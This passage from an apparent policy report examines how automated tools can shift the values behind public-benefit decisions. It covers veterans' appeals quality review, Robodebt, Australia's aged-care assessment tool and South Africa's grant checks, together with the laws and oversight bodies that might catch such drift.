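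Surveys also can't detect a change that officials haven't noticed, and an official who scores 9 for helpfulness may still refuse most waivers. Observation is the best way to learn what happens between opening a file and deciding it. An observer can note whether the official opens the applicant's letter or only the summary, whether she phones, and whether she enters a false figure to get the result she wants. But people may work more carefully when they are watched, as the caseworkers in the recorded Colorado meetings may have done. An observer who sits with ten officials for two days each, at 30 cases a day, sees 600 cases but learns the habits of only ten people. Software logs could cover every official, and they would show that someone closed a 50-page transcript after 20 seconds, though not whether she had read it the day before.

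### How large a change should trigger a review?

An agency that decides what counts as a large change before it sees the results will be less tempted to explain them away. It might commit to a review if the share of deserving applicants who get a waiver falls at least 10 points below the baseline and the 95% interval for the change excludes zero. The fall from 70% to 45% would meet both conditions. The 10-point threshold is itself a value judgment about how many more people in hardship the agency is willing to refuse before it investigates.

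An institution should always compare each new measurement with the original baseline. If the waiver rate falls by a quarter of a point each month, it falls by nine points in three years, but no month looks much different from the one before. A yearly report that compares each year only with the last would show three unremarkable falls of three points.

The more often an agency tests for a change in its values, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, an agency that tests every month has a 46% chance of at least one in a year when nothing has changed (1 − 0.95¹²). Testing four times a year with a 1% risk per test reduces this to about 4%, but the agency may then notice a real change later or need more cases to detect it.

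Averages can also stay level while one group loses. Suppose the agency grants 270 of 1,000 waiver requests in both years. In the first year, it grants 27% of requests both from the 800 people with a lease and from the 200 without one. In the second year, it grants 30% of requests from people with a lease and 15% from people without one, who now get 30 waivers instead of 54. The trigger therefore has to apply to each group the agency named at the start.

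When a measurement crosses the threshold, the institution investigates but does not automatically withdraw the tool. Investigators compare the timing of the change with the dates of new laws, guidance, quotas and software versions. If a minister had openly ordered stricter decisions that spring, the measurements would still be correct, but the change would be an authorised reform.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

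Several American agencies that practice mass adjudication, which means deciding huge numbers of individual cases, have measured the quality of their decisions for decades. *Due process and mass adjudication* traces this history at three of them and finds that it was very unclear what the measurements were for. The best-documented example is the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides around 100,000 appeals a year, mostly over disability benefits. Its experience shows how a measure can look careful and still miss what matters, although its judges are people and its quality review was not designed to study AI.

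*VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), GAO testimony to Congress, describes the process. Each month, staff lawyers review about 300 randomly chosen draft decisions. They count only errors that the Board calls "undebatable", out of respect for the judges' discretion. In the 2022 fiscal year, they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer appeals system, an accuracy rate of 91.9%, just below the Board's 92% target.

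Veterans who disagree with the Board can go to a federal court, which sent back about 80% of the decisions it received over three years. The Board says this figure exaggerates its failings. More than 92% of its decisions never reach the court, and most of the returned cases come from agreements between the two sides, often because the Board didn't explain its findings well enough. The court reverses only one or two dozen decisions a year. These are fair points, since a poor explanation doesn't prove that the veteran should have won.

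The two figures could both be right. If 8% of decisions go to court and the court returns 80% of those, it returns 6.4% of all decisions, which is less than the Board's own error rate of 8.1%. But veterans would have to have found and appealed most of the flawed decisions, and the reviewers would have to have found the same flaws as the court. Earlier evidence suggests that the reviewers did not find the same flaws. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, reports that the court returned nearly three-quarters of the appealed decisions that reviewers had passed as free of error.

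That finding comes from Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), whose paper *Quality review of mass adjudication* used the Board's random selection as an experiment. The paper covers nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. Reviewers checked between 5% and 10% of draft decisions and sent judges a memo when they found a legal error. The review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. If it had worked, the court should have returned a smaller share of the checked decisions than of the unchecked ones. Ho and colleagues concluded that this was probably by design, because a lenient definition of error helped the Board report high accuracy but left fewer mistakes to correct. David Ames, a co-author, had run the review office.

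In 2002, *Veterans' Benefits* concluded that the Board's measure understated its accuracy because it counted too many kinds of deficiency. The later measure barely changed despite a large change in working conditions. According to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, the Board's output rose by 62%, from 52,661 decisions in 2017 to 85,288 in 2018, yet it reported 94% accuracy for 2018.

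The word "undebatable" is the main problem for measuring value drift, because drift happens among lawful outcomes, where reasonable officials can disagree. If the benefits agency used the Board's definition, it would count none of its 30 additional refusals of people in hardship as errors, and it could report 92% accuracy both before and after adopting the tool.

GAO also asked the Board to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently. GAO had recommended such checks at every level of the veterans' system in 2002, according to an earlier GAO testimony also titled *VA Disability Benefits*. The Board refused, arguing that judges must be independent and that outcomes should vary with the facts. GAO replied that it wanted to find misunderstandings of the law, not to force judges to agree. *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a GAO web page that has since been updated, reports that the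 Board adopted written procedures for its calculations in December 2024 and now tracks whether judges say they will correct the errors reviewers find. The Board still rejected the consistency study in March 2025.

The Social Security Administration has done this kind of study. It produced "heat maps" showing how common each type of error was among its judges, so managers could see whether one judge kept making a mistake or many judges made it. Since 2011, its judges have also been able to compare their own results with office, regional and national figures.

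Such comparisons would help find a judge who has moved away from the others, but not a change that all the judges share. If every official at the benefits agency went from waiving 27% of debts to waiving 18%, they would be as consistent with one another as before. To detect a shared change, an agency has to compare its present decisions with its past ones. The Board already draws about 300 random cases a month, so it could mix old files with new ones. It could then ask its reviewers how they would have decided each case, as well as whether the judge made an undebatable error.

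## Who should watch for value drift, and what lets them act on it?

Suppose the benefits agency's reviewers find that officials now waive 45% of the debts that deserve a waiver, down from 70% before the tool. If the reviewers tell only a manager who has a recovery target, the manager may not pass the finding on. Someone has to notice the change, have a reason to care, and be able to make the agency respond. Several groups could do this, but each has failed at least once.

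| Monitor | What they can see | What they can compel | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line staff | Individual cases, including details missing from the file | A different result in one case, if the system allows it | Colorado caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around wrong rules |
| Internal auditors and lawyers | Settings, statistics and legal advice | Usually nothing, because they advise managers | Dutch tax managers ignored their own lawyer's advice to compensate parents |
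| Ombudsmen | Complaints from many people, and the agency's documents | Answers and documents, but not a new decision | Australia's Ombudsman reported on Robodebt in 2017 without addressing whether it was lawful |
| Courts | The evidence that the two sides bring | An end to an unlawful practice | The Dutch Council of State upheld all-or-nothing repayment for years |
| Legislatures | Testimony, budgets and reports | A change in the law | The Dutch parliament demanded a tougher line on fraud under a law with no hardship clause |
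| Affected people | Their own result, and sometimes the reasons | A review of their own case | Robodebt recipients confirmed their yearly income without knowing that the system would average it |

Officials, auditors and judges each see only part of the evidence of value drift, so they are more likely to catch it if they can pass what they know to someone with the power to act. An official who hears a debtor sounding confused on the phone may not know that refusals have risen across the country. An auditor can see the national trend but not the phone call. A judge usually sees one refusal, which may be lawful.

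### What the Ombudsman did not know

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman can investigate a federal agency without a complaint, and did so with Robodebt in early 2017. According to Open Forum's *Learning the lessons from “robodebt”*, Serena Wilson of the Department of Social Services misled the investigation and concealed legal advice that the scheme was unlawful. The Ombudsman's report that April covered fairness and administration but not whether the scheme was lawful. The department resumed the online system, and the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone for another two and a half years.

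The Ombudsman could demand documents but had to rely on officials to reveal which ones mattered. The royal commission later recommended that agencies be legally required to assist such investigations. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has carried out the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. It considers the reforms sufficient to prevent this kind of misconduct.

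They would help less with value drift, because there may be no incriminating memo to hand over. If nobody decided to become stricter or recorded a baseline, an official could truthfully tell the Ombudsman that the hardship rule had not changed. An ombudsman looking for drift therefore needs to draw a random sample of old and new files and have independent reviewers decide them again.

### Aged care assessors without an override

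A more recent Australian case shows several monitors watching the same tool. Since November 2025, older people who want government-funded help at home have been assessed with the Integrated Assessment Tool. A human assessor enters information about the person, and an algorithm sets the funding level. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the algorithm as rules-based. The assessor cannot change that level, even if it looks clinically wrong.

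Early guidance had promised assessors an override, according to HelloCare (2026). The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the decision to remove it came in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The removal was therefore a policy decision and not drift, but the people who had to work with it learned of it late.

Assessors could see bad results but not correct them, so much of the evidence came from older people and their families. HelloCare reports that these people made 989 requests for review in roughly the tool's first seven months, compared with 170 in the whole previous financial year. The new funding scheme that arrived with the tool may explain part of the rise. Reviewers varied or set aside 132 of the 224 decisions they ruled on (59%), according to figures in Aged Care Guide, although people who ask for a review probably have stronger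 cases than those who don't.

In April 2026 the Ombudsman was investigating the complaints but not the algorithm, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). The Ombudsman's October report went further, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). It found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably and had not explained how answers to its questions produce results. The department cited 22,000 live trials of the questions, but the Ombudsman said these had used earlier versions of the tool. The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or estimate how many people had received a wrong one.

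The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let officials replace an inappropriate result. The department "noted" the recommendation but did not commit to acting on it. In January 2027 the department expects to open a narrower review route for exceptional circumstances.

The Senate has more power but cannot change the law alone. It voted to restore the override, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, but the bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee was still calling for legislation in late November. But the Senate's hearings made the override's history public, which neither the assessors nor the families could have done by themselves.

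### South Africa's automated income checks

A court can strike down a rule that an ombudsman can only criticise. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020, pays R370 a month (about US$23) to people with little or no income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that regulations passed in April 2022 restricted applications to an online system and often treated its automated checks as final. The system searched government databases and applicants' bank accounts, and one test of income was whether any money had arrived in an account. If an applicant's sister sent her R700 towards a funeral, the deposit could make it look as if she had an income.

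The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government had estimated the target group at 18.3 million. The government also lowered the income limit that year, so the checks were not the only cause.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants began legal proceedings in July 2023. In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. The court also ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income limit in line with living costs and gradually increase the grant. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* that Twala saw such a purpose in the system's design. If Twala was right, the exclusions were intended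 and do not count as value drift.

The government appealed. The Treasury argues that the judge treated the grant as general poverty relief and assumed about 18 million eligible applicants when there were only 8 to 10 million (allAfrica, *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*). It also warned that complying could cost up to R139 billion a year (GroundUp, *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*). The appeal judges asked whether the online system unfairly shuts out people without phones or internet access.

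According to Roberts (2026), the applicants pointed to a 33% error rate in the databases and the rejection of 99% of appeals, which they called a "massive red flag". If the databases are wrong that often, the 99% rejection rate more likely means that the appeals repeat the original mistakes than that almost all the original decisions were correct.

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*), more than four and a half years after the regulations took effect. About 8 million people now receive the grant, and the government says it cannot finalise the policy meant to replace the grant until the court decides.

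The campaigners at least had written regulations to challenge. If the regulations had mentioned only "income", and officials had gradually become more suspicious of small deposits, the campaigners would first have had to prove there was a pattern.

### Which laws would catch a stricter agency?

Most of the available laws would not cover the benefits agency's drop from 70% to 45% if every refusal rested on a lawful reading of "hardship" and refusals rose equally in every group, because there would be neither a legal error nor discrimination.

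The oldest of them is the common-law rule against fettering discretion. An official with a lawful choice may follow a policy but must not apply it so rigidly that no argument could change the decision. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a company wanted investment grants for gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and the ministry refused to pay for items under £25. The House of Lords allowed the limit because officials had considered the company's arguments. A program that refuses every waiver above a savings limit, with no way to raise unusual facts, would probably break the rule. Officials would not break it by refusing more applicants than before, as long as they listened to each one.

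A legislature can also set the rule aside by authorising a computer to decide. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel advises in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that a system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision. It notes that Senate committees then check whether the system could fetter discretion by applying preset criteria inflexibly. In *Use of automated decision making by government*, the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of federal legislation that authorise automated decisions, some with few safeguards. A bill on disability support would go further and let software exercise discretion, according to Barlow's *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns*.

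An institution can also break the law by leaving its software unchanged when the law changes. In 2022 Australia's parliament gave officials discretion over whether to cancel some jobseekers' payments, but the computer system went on cancelling them automatically. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) reports that the Ombudsman found 964 unlawful cancellations up to July 2024. A lawyer could find that failure by comparing the statute with the system, but the same comparison might miss value drift, because the statute and the system's settings may both be unchanged.

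The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes the most detailed duties. It treats AI systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. Designers must build these systems so that people can understand, disregard and stop them, and agencies must assign oversight to staff with the necessary training, authority and support. Public bodies must also assess a system's likely effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

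None of these duties applies yet. They would have begun in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those used in public benefits, citing delays in technical standards and national authorities. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, unless a significant change to a system's design brings the duties forward, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. An official's gradually increasing reliance on the same tool doesn't change its design, so it would not bring the duties forward.

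An agency could create a baseline by recording in the impact assessment how often it grants waivers. But the Act mainly covers the risks a system creates, including discrimination, and does not require anyone to check whether officials have become stricter. It also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt. The 2026 amendments let agencies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check more kinds of system for bias, but do not require anyone to check.

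European data protection law may apply sooner. In the SCHUFA case, a German credit-scoring company argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. People are then entitled to safeguards, which can include human intervention and a chance to contest the result. An agency therefore cannot avoid the law by having an official click "accept" on every score. The ruling gives agencies a reason to measure how much their staff rely on a tool, but this would not show whether staff now tolerate more wrongful refusals.

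Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, comes closer. It covers hand-coded rules as well as AI, including systems that only support an official's decision. Federal departments must publish an impact assessment that places the system on one of four levels, and a person must make the final decision at the top two. Departments must also monitor outcomes on a schedule for unintended results. The benefits agency would find the fall from 70% to 45% if it monitored waivers for people in hardship, but not if it monitored only processing times and gaps between groups.

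Amsterdam and Helsinki introduced algorithm registers in 2020. These are public lists of the systems a government uses and what they are for, which help people discover that a tool exists. People can't detect drift from an entry that never changes. If entries gave each year's override rates, separately for waivers and refusals, people could at least ask about changes in them.

Australia still has no general framework for automated decision-making, although its government accepted all 56 of the royal commission's recommendations at least in principle, according to Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek's *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*. A public consultation ended in January 2025, according to the Attorney-General’s Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, but the department was still consulting in September 2026. That month the MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill based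 on her earlier proposals, described in her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). It includes a human override for high-risk decisions and a right to a quick review. The government is unlikely to support it, according to her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

The bill would help people who know that their own result is wrong. Watching for drift better suits another body that the royal commission recommended, which would monitor and audit automated decisions across government. That body would need the power to compare old decisions with new ones, as well as to check that each program follows the law.

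### Does human oversight make bad tools acceptable?

Many of these laws rely on a person to correct the machine. Ben Green, who ran the loan and pretrial experiments with Chen, reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argues that most people can't provide the oversight these policies require, since officials often accept a tool's bad advice and override its good advice. The promise of oversight still reassures the public, so agencies can adopt tools that would otherwise be unacceptable. When something goes wrong, the official who approved the result can take the blame instead of the managers who chose the tool or the company that sold it.

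For example, a tool might give wrong advice in 100 of 1,000 cases. The agency would never accept 100 wrong decisions, but it adopts the tool because officials will check every case. They correct 30 of the errors but also overrule 20 correct recommendations. The agency therefore makes 90 wrong decisions, with an official named as the decision-maker in each.

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their form of oversight works. The public could then review that evidence, and an agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

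One reply is that oversight sometimes works. In the Colorado child protection trial, social workers who could see a risk score got results at least as good as those estimated for following the score alone. That fits Green's proposal, because the county tested the arrangement before relying on it. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux suggests designing oversight on the assumption that the overseers are fallible too, for instance by having them decide in groups and serve for limited periods.

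Removing the human override in Australian aged care did not remove the disputed tool. A person with an obviously wrong result still needs someone who can change it. An agency can therefore offer an override as a remedy for individuals without treating it as proof that the tool is safe. Public review can also fail. A Cabinet committee approved Robodebt based on a proposal that left out income averaging, and a public hearing on the same proposal might not have caught the omission either.

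### Five conditions for acting in time

These failures suggest some working conditions that an agency could set before it introduces a tool.

| Condition | In the debt case | A failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| An owner for each value choice | A named director approves the 14-day limit for sending a bank statement | Robodebt's Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging |
| Protected time and authority to override | The daily quota allows for rejected proposals | Aged care assessors could not change results they thought were wrong |
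| A hardship route outside the system | An applicant can reach an official who can grant a waiver without the program | South African applicants could appeal only online |
| Notice of updates | The supplier announces a new model 30 days ahead | ICE stopped its tool from recommending release, and outsiders had to work out when |
| A level of drift at which use stops | The agency suspends the tool if waivers for people in hardship fall by 20 points | Robodebt resumed in 2017 after a report that relied on misleading information |

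To approve averaging, an owner would have had to state in writing that the agency would treat a year's income as if people had earned it evenly. Lawyers and ministers could then have objected. The owner could still have made a bad choice, and someone willing to mislead Cabinet might also have signed a false statement.

Protected time may reduce output less than managers fear. In the earlier example, an official needs 13 minutes for a case and another 10 to reject a proposal. If she disagrees with a fifth of the proposals, she needs 15 minutes per case on average and can finish 28 cases in a 420-minute day. The agency would have to lower her daily quota from 30 to 28.

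The hardship route needs its own staff and budget, or its queue will become another reason to refuse people. The number of people using it can also serve as a warning. If monthly use rises from the usual 20 people to 80 after an update, the agency should examine the update before hiring more staff to take calls. Australia's planned review route for aged care could provide the same warning if the government publishes how many people use it and why.

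Notice of an update is useful only if the old model stays available long enough for the agency to run its test cases through both models. The agency should therefore write this overlap into the contract, along with the right to refuse an update that makes recommendations harsher. A supplier that plans to retire the old model may not agree, but then the agency at least knows the risk before it buys.

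The threshold for suspending a tool should be higher than the threshold for reviewing it, because suspension also harms people if their applications then wait for months. An agency can suspend a tool safely only if enough officials still know how to decide cases without it. Amsterdam could drop Smart Check after the pilot partly because its caseworkers were still doing the job themselves. Someone outside the agency who has independently examined the case files should decide whether to restart the tool, since the managers who depend on its savings have the most reason to believe the problem is over.
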